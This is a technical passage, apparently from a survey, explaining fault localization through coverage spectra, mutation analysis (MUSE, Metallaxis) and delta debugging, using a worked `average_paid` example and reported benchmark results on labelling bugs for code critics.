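The function behaves as before, and the defect is on line 5 again, where the -1 should be 0. But now all five tests run lines 2 to 6, so each of these lines scores 2/√10 = 0.63. Changing the formula wouldn't help, because all five lines have the same counts. Adding tests wouldn't help either, because the task guarantees at least one paid order, so every valid test enters the loop and runs all five lines.

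Yang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. They say it occurs when at least half of the function's covered lines, including the faulty one, are run by the same numbers of passing and failing tests as the faulty line. Whether it occurs depends on the defect's location as well as the program. The original nine-line version doesn't collapse for the defect on line 5, but it would if the mistake were `count += 2` on line 8, because line 8 ties with five of the other six covered lines.

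Tracking conditions as well as lines can sometimes break the tie. Naish and colleagues observe that a tool can track any condition as if it were a line by inserting an `if` statement that tests the condition and does nothing. With `if refunded: pass` inside the loop, the `pass` would run only in C, D and E and score 0.82. The developer would learn that the failures involve refunded orders, but not whether line 4 or line 5 contains the bug. Somebody also has to choose which conditions to track. The softmax function that adds the largest input instead of subtracting it has no branch to track, and the useful condition would be whether any shifted value is positive.

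SemBugs gives an idea of how well coverage works on real defects inside expressions:

| SemBugs, 809 programs | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op | 16.2% | 43.9% | 62.9% |
| D* | 15.9% | 43.5% | 62.7% |
| Ochiai | 15.7% | 43.1% | 62.7% |
| Tarantula | 12.5% | 38.6% | 58.7% |

The theoretically optimal formula beats Ochiai by half a point at the first rank, which is about four programs. Ties affect the results far more than the choice of formula. Unless one of them crashes, statements in an unbranched block always run together and so get the same score. Under Yang and colleagues' worst-rank rule for ties, a faulty line can rank first only if no other line has the same score. Line 5 of the original `average_paid` ranks first because it is alone in its branch, and a second statement there would have pushed it to rank 2. The steep rise from Top-1 to Top-5 is consistent with the right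 block often ranking highest when the formula cannot separate the lines within it.

Wrong conditions are the hardest kind of defect for this method. When a condition was too broad or too narrow, Ochiai's Top-1 accuracy was 5.7% in one pattern and 1.2% in the other, compared with 33.3% for calls to the wrong function. A condition runs whether it turns out true or false, so the lines in the branch below it often look more suspicious than the condition itself.

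Suppose line 5 of the original program correctly read `pass`, and line 4 wrongly read `if refunded or price > 25:`. Only test B would fail, because the function would skip the paid order of 30. Line 5 would score 0.50 and line 4 would score 0.45, so the harmless `pass` would be the top suspect. Line 12 in Callaghan and Fischer's example became the top suspect in the same way.

Coverage collapse affected 185 of the SemBugs programs (22.9%). Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 2.2% of these programs and in the top five in 44.9%. The method contributed little to these successes, because under the worst-rank rule, a line that ties with at least half of the covered lines can rank first only if the function has one or two covered lines, and in the top five only if it has ten or fewer.

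SemBugs is a difficult test for coverage because its defects leave the structure of the function unchanged, but the problem seems to be worse in shorter programs. Yang and colleagues also examined 33 programs from QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known defects. These programs average 12.2 lines, compared with 35.5 in SemBugs, and 19 of the 33 collapsed.

Models that answer programming exercises mostly write functions about this long. A short function has few branches that a test could skip, and conditional expressions and comprehensions hide some of those from line coverage.

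Collapse is easy to overlook because the scores still look meaningful. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2025) gives its repair model only the lines with an Ochiai score above 0.5. When every test runs every line, the score is the square root of the share of tests that fail, so all the lines pass this cut-off if more than a quarter of the tests fail. In both versions of `average_paid`, two of five tests fail, so every line that the tests ran would pass.

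### How often model-written code has a usable spectrum

Jha measured this in September 2026. Three open models, with 26 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote one program per task for three Python benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a part of LiveCodeBench. Of these programs, 488 failed the full tests. Jha tried to localize each failure twice, first using only the *public tests* (the few that a code generator can see) and then using *strong tests* (a larger suite with up to 80 additional tests per task).

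For each program, Jha took the block of code spanning all lines tied for the highest Ochiai score. The spectrum counted as usable if at least one test failed and the block covered no more than 60% of the source lines. The public tests gave a usable spectrum for 44 programs (9.0%), and the strong tests for 177 (36.3%). Usable spectra may be slightly more common than these figures show, because the study also rejected programs with no room for an unrelated block of equal length, which its repair trial needed as a control.

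The largest obstacle with public tests was that 212 of the 488 programs passed all of them. If the public tests for `average_paid` were A and B, the function would pass both, leaving no failing run to compare with the passing ones. Adding only test D would put line 5 first, with a score of 1.00 compared with 0.58 for the other lines.

The strong tests almost eliminated this obstacle, but even with them only 62 of the 212 programs had a usable spectrum. In most of the rest, too many statements tied for the top rank because they always ran together. The version with conditional expressions would fail Jha's check under any test suite, since lines 2 to 6 make up 83% of its source.

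A deployed repair tool is limited to the 9%, but someone mining training data for a critic can reach the 36%, because they run the localizer before training, on tasks that already have a grading suite. The localizer can use the strong tests even if the critic will later see only public tests or none. This yields roughly four times as many labels from the same failing programs.

Those labels may mark the wrong line even when the spectrum is usable. Jha's audit measured the size of the suspicious block, which was usually small, with a median of about 6% of the file under the strong tests. The programs have no labelled defects, so the audit cannot show how often the block contained the real defect. The SemBugs results for wrong conditions suggest a systematic error in which some labels fall on a correct line in the branch below the faulty condition.

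Ties can also produce false labels that go unnoticed. Jha's pipeline at first took the single line with the highest score, so line order decided ties. On the six-line version of `average_paid`, code that keeps the first maximum it finds would return line 2. A critic trained on such labels would learn to flag the opening lines of a function. Jha fixed this by treating all the tied lines as one block and rejecting the program if the block is too wide.

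Rejecting wide ties makes the training set cleaner but less representative. In the programs that remain, some tests skip the most suspicious lines, so defects in straight-line code will be rare among the labels, even though they are common among the failures. Labeling the rejected programs requires information that coverage doesn't contain, such as how changing one of the tied lines affects the test results.

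## Ranking lines by mutating them

Changing a line can distinguish it from others that always run with it, which coverage cannot do. For example, if an edit to line 5 of `average_paid` makes the failing tests pass, we learn something about line 5 that coverage doesn't show. *Mutation-based fault localization* automates such edits. A tool makes many copies of the faulty program, called *mutants*, each with one small change such as a swapped operator or a different constant. It runs the tests on every mutant and compares the results with those of the original program. A test *kills* a mutant if the test's result changes.

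Testers have long graded test suites by planting changes, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests detect. In fault localization the program is already faulty, so a change can make failing tests pass as well as make passing tests fail.

### A partial fix or a stand-in for the defect

The two main methods, MUSE and Metallaxis, interpret a mutant differently. MUSE treats it as a possible partial fix. *Hybrid-MUSE*, by Moon, Kim and colleagues, bases the method on two conjectures, that changing a faulty statement should make more failing tests pass than changing a correct one, and that changing a correct statement should make more passing tests fail. They checked both on 51 faulty versions of five C programs. On average, a mutant of a faulty statement made 13.3 failing tests pass, compared with 2.0 for a mutant of a correct statement. A mutant of a correct statement made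 49.9 passing tests fail, compared with 11.3 for a mutant of a faulty one.

Metallaxis looks for mutants, which are small changes to the code, that affect the tests in the same way as the defect. If a mutant affects the tests that already fail and few of the others, the defect is probably on the mutated line, even if the mutant doesn't repair anything.

Both methods score each mutant and then combine the mutant scores for each line. N_f and N_p are again the numbers of failing and passing tests.

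| Method | Score of one mutant | Score of a line | What kills a mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | repaired/N_f − α × broken/N_p | average over its mutants | a test changes between pass and fail |
| Metallaxis | k_f / √(N_f × (k_f + k_p)) | highest among its mutants | any change in a test's output or error message |

"Repaired" is the number of failing tests that pass on the mutant, and "broken" is the number of passing tests that fail on it. k_f and k_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that kill the mutant. The Metallaxis score is the Ochiai formula with "killed the mutant" in place of "ran the line".

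The weight α balances the two halves of the MUSE score, because mutants usually break far more tests than they repair. *Transforming Programs and Tests in Tandem for Fault Localization* (Li and Zhang, 2017) gives it as (F/N_f) × (N_p/P), where F is the number of repairs over all mutants of the program and P is the number of breakages. With this weight, all the mutants' scores add up to zero, so a positive score means a mutant did better than average.

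Three mutants of `average_paid` show how this works:

| Mutant | Repairs | Breaks | Failing tests that kill it (Metallaxis) | MUSE | Metallaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 5: `count -= 0` | D, E | none | D, E | 1 | 1 |
| Line 8: `count += 2` | D | A, B | D, E | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Line 9: `total * count` | none | B | D | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The mutant of line 5 is a complete fix. The mutant of line 8 repairs test D by luck, because the paid order brings `count` to 2, the refund brings it back to 1, and 10 divided by 1 is the right answer. But it breaks A, which now returns 5, and B, which now returns 10. E still fails, though its wrong answer changes from 30 to 10. Multiplying on line 9 breaks B, which now returns 80. D still fails, but it returns 0 where it used to raise an exception, and E still returns 30. The three mutants make three repairs and three breakages, so α is (3/2) × (3/3) = 1.5,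 and the mutant of line 8 scores 1/2 − 1.5 × 2/3 = −0.5.

Test C counted against line 5 under coverage, but it doesn't here, because its result is still 0 with `count -= 0` and so it doesn't kill the mutant. C would kill the mutant if we compared variables instead of results, since `count` changes from 1 to 2. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (Shin and Bae, 2016) calls a difference in output strong killing and a difference in internal state weak killing. Other papers use "strong" and "weak" for the MUSE and Metallaxis definitions.

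Even under the Metallaxis definition, a line's score can rise by accident. In Python, dividing 30 by 1 gives 30.0, while multiplying them gives 30. A tool that compares the text of error messages would count the mutant of line 9 as changing test E, which would raise line 9's score from 0.5 to 0.82. Li and Zhang suggest that Metallaxis may be too sensitive to such changes and MUSE not sensitive enough.

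Mutation also works on the six-line version of the function, where coverage failed. Line 5 of that version contains both the faulty -1 and the correct 1. Changing the -1 to 0 repairs D and E, and changing the 1 to 2 has the same effects as the mutant of line 8 above. MUSE averages the two mutants' scores, which gives line 5 a score of 0.25, while the line with the division gets −0.5. Metallaxis takes the higher score, so line 5 gets 1 and the line with the division gets 0.5.

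Mutation can easily locate wrong conditions, which are the hardest defects for coverage to locate. In the variant where line 4 wrongly reads `if refunded or price > 25:`, coverage gave the top rank to the harmless `pass` below it. Many mutation tools have an operator that deletes part of a compound condition. Deleting `or price > 25` makes the only failing test pass and breaks no others, so line 4 gets the top score.

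### Defects that no operator can undo

Line 5's perfect score depends on the tool happening to try `count -= 0`. If it only swapped the operator, producing `count += 1`, test D would return 5 and test E would return 10, both still wrong. MUSE would then give line 5 a score of 0 and line 8 a score of 0.17, ranking line 8 first because of the lucky mutant, even though that line is correct. Metallaxis would still give line 5 a score of 1, because the change affects exactly the two failing tests.

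*Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon, 2016) shows the same weakness on the median function that returns `y` where it should return `x`. The only mutation operator used adds or subtracts 1. On the failing input 3, 1, 5, the function returns 1 instead of 3, and the two mutants of the faulty line return 2 and 0. No mutant of any line makes the test pass, so α is 0 and MUSE gives every line of the function a score of 0. Metallaxis ranks the faulty line first with 0.71, ahead of the final `return` with 0.41.

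They then compared the methods on 30 real bugs from CoREBench, a collection of bugs in the C programs Coreutils, Findutils and Grep.

| Bugs found among the first k lines | Metallaxis | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 3 | 4 |
| Top-10 | 15 | 14 |
| Top-25 | 21 | 16 |

MUSE and Metallaxis are about equal near the top of the list, since a difference of one bug at Top-1 or Top-10 is not meaningful with only 30 bugs. But MUSE's failures are much worse. It ranked one bug in the `cut` program 206th, while Metallaxis ranked it fifth. On average, a developer would read 37% of the ranked lines with MUSE before reaching a faulty one, compared with 18% with Metallaxis.

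Both methods fail on some defects because the faulty statement has no mutants. Deleting or moving a Java `return`, for example, often produces a program that doesn't compile. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, report that 10% of the real defects in Defects4J involve an executable statement that their tool could not mutate. Such statements get no score and go to the end of the ranking. For another 30% of the defects, the fix consists of adding new code. An operator that changes an existing line of `average_paid` could not supply a missing line 8, though a nearby mutant may still affect the right tests.

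Coverage scores every line that runs, so an obvious remedy is to combine it with mutation. Moon and colleagues' Hybrid-MUSE scales the MUSE score and a coverage score to the range from 0 to 1 and adds them. On their 51 faulty versions, a developer using Hybrid-MUSE would read 1.65% of the executed statements before reaching the defect, compared with 6.74% for MUSE alone and 9.25% for the coverage formula Op. For the seven versions with no usable mutant on any faulty statement, the hybrid cut the figure from 27.5% to 5.3%.

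More than half of these versions contain defects that researchers planted. The 24 real defects all come from one program, `space`. On those, MUSE alone did worse than plain Ochiai coverage (5.6% against 3.6%), and the hybrid did best (1.7%).

### Interference mutants and equivalent mutants

A mutant on a correct line can also look like a repair. If line 2 of `average_paid` starts `count` at 1 instead of 0, the function returns 10 on test D and 15 on test E, both correct, because each list contains exactly one refund and the extra 1 cancels the subtraction. Only tests A and B expose the mutant, which returns 5 and 13.33 on them instead of 10 and 20. Line 2 scores 0 under MUSE and 0.71 under Metallaxis, but without A and B it would tie with line 5 under both methods. A few public tests may therefore be too few for ranking lines by mutation, even when one of them fails.

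*FLIMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a *fault localization interference mutant* as a mutant of correct code that failing tests kill. The mutants of lines 2, 8 and 9 are all examples. The paper traces the interference to four causes, which correspond to the three conditions for a failure (execution, wrong state and propagation) and a fourth, that the test's check reveals the result. Earlier work mostly used statistical rules to remove such mutants. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune a language model to judge each mutant from the code and its test results. Because the model's answers are unstable, they estimate how far to trust each one before adjusting the suspiciousness scores.

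With this correction, the method ranked the defect first in 96 of 395 Defects4J programs (24%) and in the top five in 171. The baselines averaged 52 and 133. But they include coverage methods, other ways of correcting mutation scores, and localizers built on language models, so the difference of 44 programs in first-place rankings is not the gain over plain mutation. The correction also requires a model to judge the mutants, and one project can have thousands.

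*Equivalent mutants* change the text of a program but not its behavior, as `count -= -1` would on line 8, so no test can kill them. Liu and colleagues consider them harmless for localization, which is true for Metallaxis because it uses only the best mutant on a line. For MUSE, it depends on the version. Li and Zhang's formula averages over all the mutants on a line, so one equivalent mutant beside `count -= 0` would halve line 5's score to 0.5. Moon and colleagues avoid this by leaving out every mutant that changes no test result. These made up more than half of the mutants they generated, although some would presumably have changed a result under better tests.

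### Mutants times tests

Coverage requires one run of the test suite, while mutation requires one for each mutant. Three mutants and five tests make 15 test runs, but real tools produce far more mutants. Moon and colleagues generated an average of 98,342 for each faulty version, or 66 for each statement that a failing test had executed. Running the mutants for all 51 versions took 25 machines 19 hours.

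Pearson and colleagues spent more than 100,000 processor hours on the Defects4J programs. Even with several shortcuts, their analysis finished within 32 hours for only 265 of 395 real defects, and within a week for 355. One shortcut, which works only for Metallaxis, made it about ten times faster. If no failing test kills a mutant, Metallaxis scores that mutant 0 whatever the passing tests do, so the tool can skip running the passing tests on it.

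Running time is much less of a problem for short programs. The tests of `average_paid` execute seven lines, so with 66 mutants per line and 80 tests, a tool would make about 37,000 runs, each of which takes very little time. The slowest mutants are those that loop forever, because each one uses up its whole time limit.

### Planted defects and real ones

Before Pearson and colleagues' study, researchers had compared localizers mostly on defects that they or their tools had planted. Pearson and colleagues repeated those comparisons on both planted and real defects. They started from the 395 real defects in Defects4J, each of which comes with a faulty and a fixed version. To get comparable planted defects, they mutated the fixed version only in the statements that the real fix had changed. They dropped defects that could not produce a detectable planted counterpart or that took too long to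 analyze, which left 323 real defects and 3,242 planted ones.

They reimplemented seven techniques on shared infrastructure, so that differences in the results would come from the techniques. Five use coverage: Tarantula, Ochiai, Op, D* and Barinel. Barinel scores a line by the share of failing tests among those that run it. The other two are MUSE and Metallaxis. The table gives the mean EXAM score (lower is better), based on the first faulty statement in the ranking. Tied statements get their average rank.

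| Technique | Artificial defects | Place | Real defects | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.045 | 1 | 0.075 | 6 |
| Op | 0.053 | 2 | 0.048 | 5 |
| D* | 0.054 | 3 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Ochiai | 0.055 | 4 | 0.041 | 2 |
| Barinel | 0.060 | 5 | 0.042 | 3 |
| Tarantula | 0.060 | 6 | 0.043 | 4 |
| MUSE | 0.079 | 7 | 0.206 | 7 |

On real defects, Metallaxis falls from first place to sixth, and MUSE's score becomes more than twice as bad. Pearson and colleagues also tested ten claims from earlier papers that one technique beats another. Results on artificial defects supported seven of them. Results on real defects supported none. Four were significantly reversed, and the other six showed no significant difference. The coverage formulas differed negligibly on real defects, so the order of the first four places means little.

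MUSE collapsed on real defects because a single mutant could reverse almost none of them. A tool that plants a defect by changing `a + b` to `a - b` can also change it back, so one of the mutants is the exact fix, and MUSE ranks the faulty statement at or near the top. A tool that replaces a condition with `true` cannot restore the original, and MUSE often did very badly on those defects.

Metallaxis has a poor mean EXAM score on real defects because its failures are extreme, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that faulty statements without mutants are one reason for them. It still ranked the faulty statement better than Ochiai did in 173 cases and worse in 131, and it came first when they ranked the seven techniques on each defect and averaged the ranks. The complexity of real fixes does not fully explain the poor mean score, because Metallaxis also fell behind D* on defects confined to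 a single existing line. On those, its score worsened from 0.052 on artificial defects to 0.115 on real ones, while that of D* improved from 0.093 to 0.052.

For someone who wants one line to put in a critique, a faulty statement at rank 2,000 is no worse than one at rank 20. The two families perform about equally when measured by how often they rank the faulty statement near the top. Over all 395 real defects, Metallaxis ranked it in the top five for 29% and D* for 30%, and both ranked it in the top ten for 39%. By this measure, mutation's advantage on planted defects disappeared on real ones but did not become a disadvantage.

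Pearson and colleagues then tested 156 combinations of the techniques' components. For mutation, the definition of killing explained about 16 times as much of the variation in scores as the formula did. They also found that both methods discard useful information when a failing test runs a mutant without killing it. In Chart-1, a Defects4J bug, the faulty statement checks whether a dataset is missing. Replacing the whole condition with `true` doesn't change the failing test's result, so the mutant contributes nothing, even though the test ran it.

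Their best hybrid gives such mutants some credit and averages the result with D*. It ranked the faulty statement in the top five in 36% of cases and in the top ten in 45%. A faster variant records only which tests run each mutant, which takes a single run of the suite. Its mean EXAM score was 0.036, compared with 0.034 for the full hybrid and 0.040 for D*. Pearson and colleagues conclude that for most users the slight improvement from full mutation analysis does not justify the computation it requires.

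Li and Zhang found better results for mutation on 357 bugs from the same collection. The mean rank of the defect was 15.28 for Metallaxis and 44.99 for Ochiai coverage. They used a different mutation tool, PIT, with all 16 of its operators, which may have left fewer places without mutants. A mean rank is as sensitive to extreme failures as a mean EXAM score, so the way each study ranks code without mutants could account for much of the disagreement. This makes it hard to say how much better or worse Metallaxis is than coverage on real Java bugs in general.

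The two studies agree that the methods complement each other. Li and Zhang's technique, TraPT, learns from past bugs how much weight to give each coverage and mutation score. It ranked 65% more bugs first than the best earlier mutation method and 95% more than the best coverage method. Li and Zhang also found it useful to count each assertion in a test separately, because a test normally stops at its first failed assertion and the rest don't run. In their example, a bank account's deposit method subtracts money, and this change alone moved the faulty line from third place to first under MUSE.

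### Validating a localizer for critic data

A developer who wants to label failing programs for a critic needs to know how often the localizer is right, and the easiest way to find out is to test it on planted bugs. Pearson and colleagues' results show that this test is unreliable. If the developer plants bugs by swapping operators, as Daxerer and colleagues did when they tested language models, a mutation-based localizer can swap them back. It will then seem very accurate for a reason that may not apply to the bugs the critic has to explain.

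Subtracting a fixed amount from a technique's score on artificial defects would not reliably predict its score on real ones. Metallaxis and MUSE had worse mean scores on real defects than on artificial ones, while all five coverage formulas had better mean scores on real defects. For each technique, scores on the two kinds of defect were at most moderately correlated.

All of these comparisons use code that people wrote, so extending them to bugs that a model makes unprompted is an inference, though a plausible one. Some of those bugs resemble line 5 of `average_paid`, where a single constant is wrong and an ordinary mutation operator repairs it. But most of the 418 failures that remained after FLARE's repairs needed new reasoning or a different algorithm, which swapping an operator will rarely provide. A localizer's accuracy on model-written code should therefore depend heavily on how many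 of the bugs are small slips. Planted bugs can't be used to measure that share, so a hand-labelled sample of the model's own failures is a better check, even if it contains only a hundred programs.

The developer could also keep only the programs for which some mutant passes every test. With a strong test suite, most of those labels should be right. But this filter keeps only programs whose defects a mutation operator can undo, so a critic trained on them would see many wrong constants and reversed comparisons, and hardly any missing cases or misread tasks.

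## Isolating the faulty edit with delta debugging

A language model can write any edit, including those that a mutation tool's operators can't produce, so a developer can keep asking it for new versions of `average_paid` until one passes all five tests. That version often contains other changes besides the repair, and a plain diff marks them all. *Delta debugging* narrows a set of differences to a small subset that still produces the outcome of interest.

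Suppose the model returns this version:

```
 1  def average_paid(orders):
 2      total = 0
 3      count = 0
 4      for price, refunded in orders:
 5          if refunded:
 6              continue
 7          else:
 8              total += price
 9              count += 1
10      return total / count if count else 0
```

The diff makes three edits to the original program. Edit 2 splits line 2 into two assignments, edit 5 replaces the subtraction on line 5 with `continue` (which moves on to the next order), and edit 9 guards against division by zero on line 9. A dataset labeled from this diff would mark lines 2, 5 and 9 as faulty, and two of those labels would be wrong.

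### The ddmin algorithm

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes the standard algorithm, ddmin. It needs a set of changes and a test of whether a given subset of them produces a particular outcome. The full set must produce that outcome, and the empty set must not. Here the changes are the three edits, and the outcome is that all five tests pass.

1. Divide the current set into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
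2. Apply each part alone. If one produces the outcome, keep only that part and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and apply the rest. If this produces the outcome, drop the part, lower n by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, double n, up to the number of changes left, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when every part is a single change and no further reduction works.

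On the three edits, ddmin needs three runs of the test suite:

| Run | Edits applied | Test D (expects 10) | Test E (expects 15) | All five tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | division by zero | 30 | no |
| 2 | 5 and 9 | 10 | 15 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | yes |

Run 2 eliminates edit 2, and run 3 eliminates edit 9. Only edit 5 remains, and ddmin cannot drop it because the program with no edits fails.

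### Minimality and cost

The result of ddmin is *1-minimal*, meaning that dropping any single remaining change loses the outcome. It may not be the smallest possible set. Suppose the model's version contains edit 5 and also starts `count` at 1 on line 2 and divides by `count - 1` on line 9. Dropping any one of these edits makes some test fail, so the set of three is 1-minimal, even though edit 5 would be enough by itself.

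In this case ddmin still finds edit 5, because it tries every remaining edit alone before it stops. So if it returns two or more edits, none of them works alone. But it can return a larger set that contains a two-edit repair. Ruling that out by testing could mean trying every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional edit.

For n changes, ddmin needs about log₂ n runs in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst, which is 18 for three edits. Cleve and Zeller applied a close variant to a new version of the debugger GDB that had stopped working correctly. The update consisted of 8,721 text changes, and most combinations didn't produce a consistent program. Nearly all the tests were therefore *unresolved*, meaning they showed neither success nor the failure in question. The search still isolated the one responsible change in 470 runs, far below the worst case of about 76 million.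 At 190 seconds per run, this took roughly a day. Grouping the changes by function cut the search to 97 runs and about four hours.

If a set of changes doesn't produce the outcome, the tool can speed up the search by assuming that none of its subsets will and skipping them. Cleve and Zeller show that the number of tests is then linear at worst, provided that the assumption holds and no test is unresolved. The assumption fails in the example with `count - 1`, where edits 5 and 9 together break test A but edit 5 alone passes everything. There is little reason to take that risk with a handful of edits to a short function.

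### Dependent edits and rival repairs

Some edits work only together. Suppose the passing version counts refunds separately, with `total, count, refunds = 0, 0, 0` on line 2 and `refunds += 1` on line 5. With only the line 5 edit, the program crashes on tests C, D and E because `refunds` has no starting value. The line 2 edit alone doesn't change the program's behavior. So ddmin returns both edits, although line 2 was correct.

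Searching in the opposite direction helps. Cleve and Zeller use the algorithm this way, starting from the version that works and looking for a small set of changes that makes it fail. Here, the tool would start from the passing version, undo edits, and check whether test D divides by zero again. Undoing only the edit to line 2 causes a different error, which counts as unresolved. Undoing only the edit to line 5 brings back the division by zero, so this search returns line 5 alone.

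The two directions also disagree when a passing version contains two complete repairs, such as `continue` on line 5 and a fresh count of the paid orders on line 9. The forward search returns whichever repair it tests first. The backward search returns both, because the failure comes back only when the tool undoes both. Someone collecting labels for a critic could therefore run both searches and set aside the programs where the results differ, which would take a few more test runs.

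Agreement between the two searches doesn't prove that the line is wrong. If the model's only change is the fresh count on line 9, both searches return line 9. Labels taken from a developer's diff have the same problem.

### When the passing version is a new program

The model might also ignore the original and write this:

```
def average_paid(orders):
    paid = [price for price, refunded in orders if not refunded]
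    return sum(paid) / len(paid)
```

This is probably the best version of the function, but it doesn't help find the defect because only the first line matches the original. If a tool treats the rest as one edit, ddmin returns the whole body. If it treats each added and deleted line as a separate edit and places the new lines first, ddmin keeps the two new lines and drops all the deletions, which leaves the subtraction in the program below a `return` that keeps it from running.

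*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) points out that grading by tests alone cannot penalize unnecessary edits or a complete rewrite. The benchmark therefore also measures how many of a model's edits were needed and how many of the bugs those edits fixed.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, measured how far models depart from the code they are supposed to fix. They collected about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and paired failed submissions with the same user's later correct ones. Filtering left 567 pairs. One filter removed about 900 submissions that were less than 60% similar to the correct program, so people also often rewrite a program instead of editing it.

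The study's similarity measure divides the number of unchanged lines by the total of unchanged, deleted and added lines. For `average_paid`, replacing only line 5 gives 8/10, or 0.80. The three-edit version keeps six lines, deletes three and adds four, which gives 6/13, or 0.46. The study reports the ratio of the model's similarity to the human's, which is 0.58 here. A ratio below 1 means that the model changed more than the person did.

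Stoica and colleagues tested three OpenAI models with three prompts: a short request for a fix with as few changed lines as possible, a longer version of that request tuned by an automatic optimizer, and a request to solve the problem from scratch. These are the results for GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three, on the 356 submissions not used for tuning:

| Similarity of the human fix | Submissions | Ratio, short prompt | Ratio, tuned prompt | Solved, short prompt | Solved, tuned prompt | Solved from scratch |
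|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 83% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 66 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 115 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 86% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.9–1 | 115 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 95% | 90% | 93% |

Relative to the person, GPT-5.1 made the most unnecessary changes where the human fix was smallest. In a 40-line program where the person changed one line, a ratio of 0.83 would correspond to about five changed lines. The smaller models changed more in the same range, where GPT-5-mini had a ratio of 0.72 and GPT-5-nano 0.64 with the short prompt.

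Writing a new solution usually worked better than fixing the old one. The exception was GPT-5.1 on the smallest fixes, where it solved 95% with the short prompt and 93% from scratch. Some of the advantage of starting from scratch may come from memorization, since Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that models often train on Codeforces problems. Asking more forcefully for small edits raised GPT-5.1's similarity ratio in every range, but the model never solved more problems and usually solved fewer.

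These results are fairly encouraging for delta debugging, as long as the developer asks for a fix. With five edits, ddmin needs at most 40 test runs, which is manageable. Solutions written from scratch had a ratio of only 0.10 to 0.15 for GPT-5.1, so they share hardly any lines with the faulty program. The lower success rate of small fixes matters less to someone collecting training data, who can sample again after a failed attempt. However, the averages don't show how many "fixes" were complete rewrites, so a pipeline would need its own similarity threshold.

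### Deleting statements

Delta debugging can also search without a passing version, by leaving out parts of the faulty program. Cleve and Zeller tried this on the statements executed in a single run. Their example is a Perl program that computes the sum and the product of the whole numbers from 0 to 5. After 176 partial runs, their tool had discarded the statement that sets the product's starting value, because multiplying by 0 makes the product 0 whatever value it starts with. The search identifies the statements that affect the output, but not which statement is wrong.

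Yang and colleagues tested a similar method as one of their baselines on SemBugs. It deletes statements from the function and keeps the smallest set it finds for which every failing test still fails and every passing test still passes. The remaining statements tie for first place in the ranking. The faulty line ranked first in 1.9% of the 809 programs and in the top five in 12.0%, compared with 15.7% and 62.7% for Ochiai coverage.

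The method has the same difficulty with `average_paid`. It can try deleting lines 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but not the loop or the condition. Deleting line 5 makes D and E pass, so line 5 has to stay. The other four lines also have to stay, because deleting line 2 makes every test crash, deleting line 7 makes test A return 0, deleting line 8 makes A divide by zero, and deleting line 9 leaves the function without a result. With all five lines left, line 5 ranks fifth under the worst-rank rule for ties. Deleting most correct statements changes the test results, as deleting the faulty one does, so deletion can't separate them. On SemBugs, an average of 12.9 statements remained.

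The tool couldn't delete conditions, so its final set contained the faulty line in only 2 of the 170 programs with a wrong condition. Yang and colleagues also limited the search to 80 test runs per program. A search over 20 statements can take up to 460 runs, so some searches may have stopped before removing all the correct statements they could.

The result therefore provides little evidence about comparing a failing program with a passing one. That comparison replaces the faulty line with working code, while the baseline can only delete it.

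### Comparing the states of two runs

Another option is to change the values of a program's variables while it runs, rather than its code. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) run a program on one passing and one failing input, and stop both runs at the same point. They copy some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing one and let it continue. If the failure appears, those values were enough to cause it, and delta debugging narrows them down, often to a single variable.

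Repeating this at other points shows where one variable stops being the cause and another takes over, which Cleve and Zeller call a *cause transition*. Their example is a C program that should sort the numbers it receives, but prints 0 and 11 when given 11 and 14. The faulty line passes the sorting function a list length of three instead of two. The cause is the variable holding the number of arguments until that call, and then the 0 stored just past the end of the list. This transition points to the faulty call, but two later ones fall on correct lines inside the sorting function.

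The method suits the six-line version of `average_paid`, where coverage gave lines 2 to 6 the same score. Here it compares test D with a passing run in which the second order is paid instead of refunded. Just before line 5 handles that order, setting `refunded` to true in the passing run is enough to cause the division by zero. Just after line 5, `refunded` no longer matters and setting `count` to 0 causes the crash, so the transition is at line 5.

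In the original nine-line version, only the failing run executes line 5, so there is no matching state to compare it with. In such cases, Cleve and Zeller's tool places the transition at the last point both runs reached, which here would be line 4. When they diagnosed a crash in the GCC compiler, the faulty call also ran only in the failing run, and the nearest transition was one step further along the flow of data. Finding it took 12 hours, mostly because reading the program's state through a debugger was slow.

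They also tested the method on 129 versions of seven small C programs, each with one planted defect. A transition fell on the defect in 4.65% of the test runs, or 5.43% if the programmer could ignore code unconnected to the transitions. In 26% of the runs, a programmer searching outward from the transitions would have found the defect after examining at most 10% of the code. The best earlier method did so in 17% of the runs and never pinpointed the defect. State comparison did better, but it rarely identified a single line to put in a critique.

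Later work addressed some of these problems. *Comparative Causality* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) prevents the copied values from mixing with the original state in unwanted ways, and it analyzes both runs symmetrically so that it can handle something missing from one of them. The earlier *Algorithms for Automatically Computing the Causal Paths of Failures* (Sumner and Zhang, 2009) first searches for a temporary patch to the failing run, then compares the run with and without it. Some of the real bugs Sumner and Zhang studied had no small set of statements to blame.

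### Shortening the failing example

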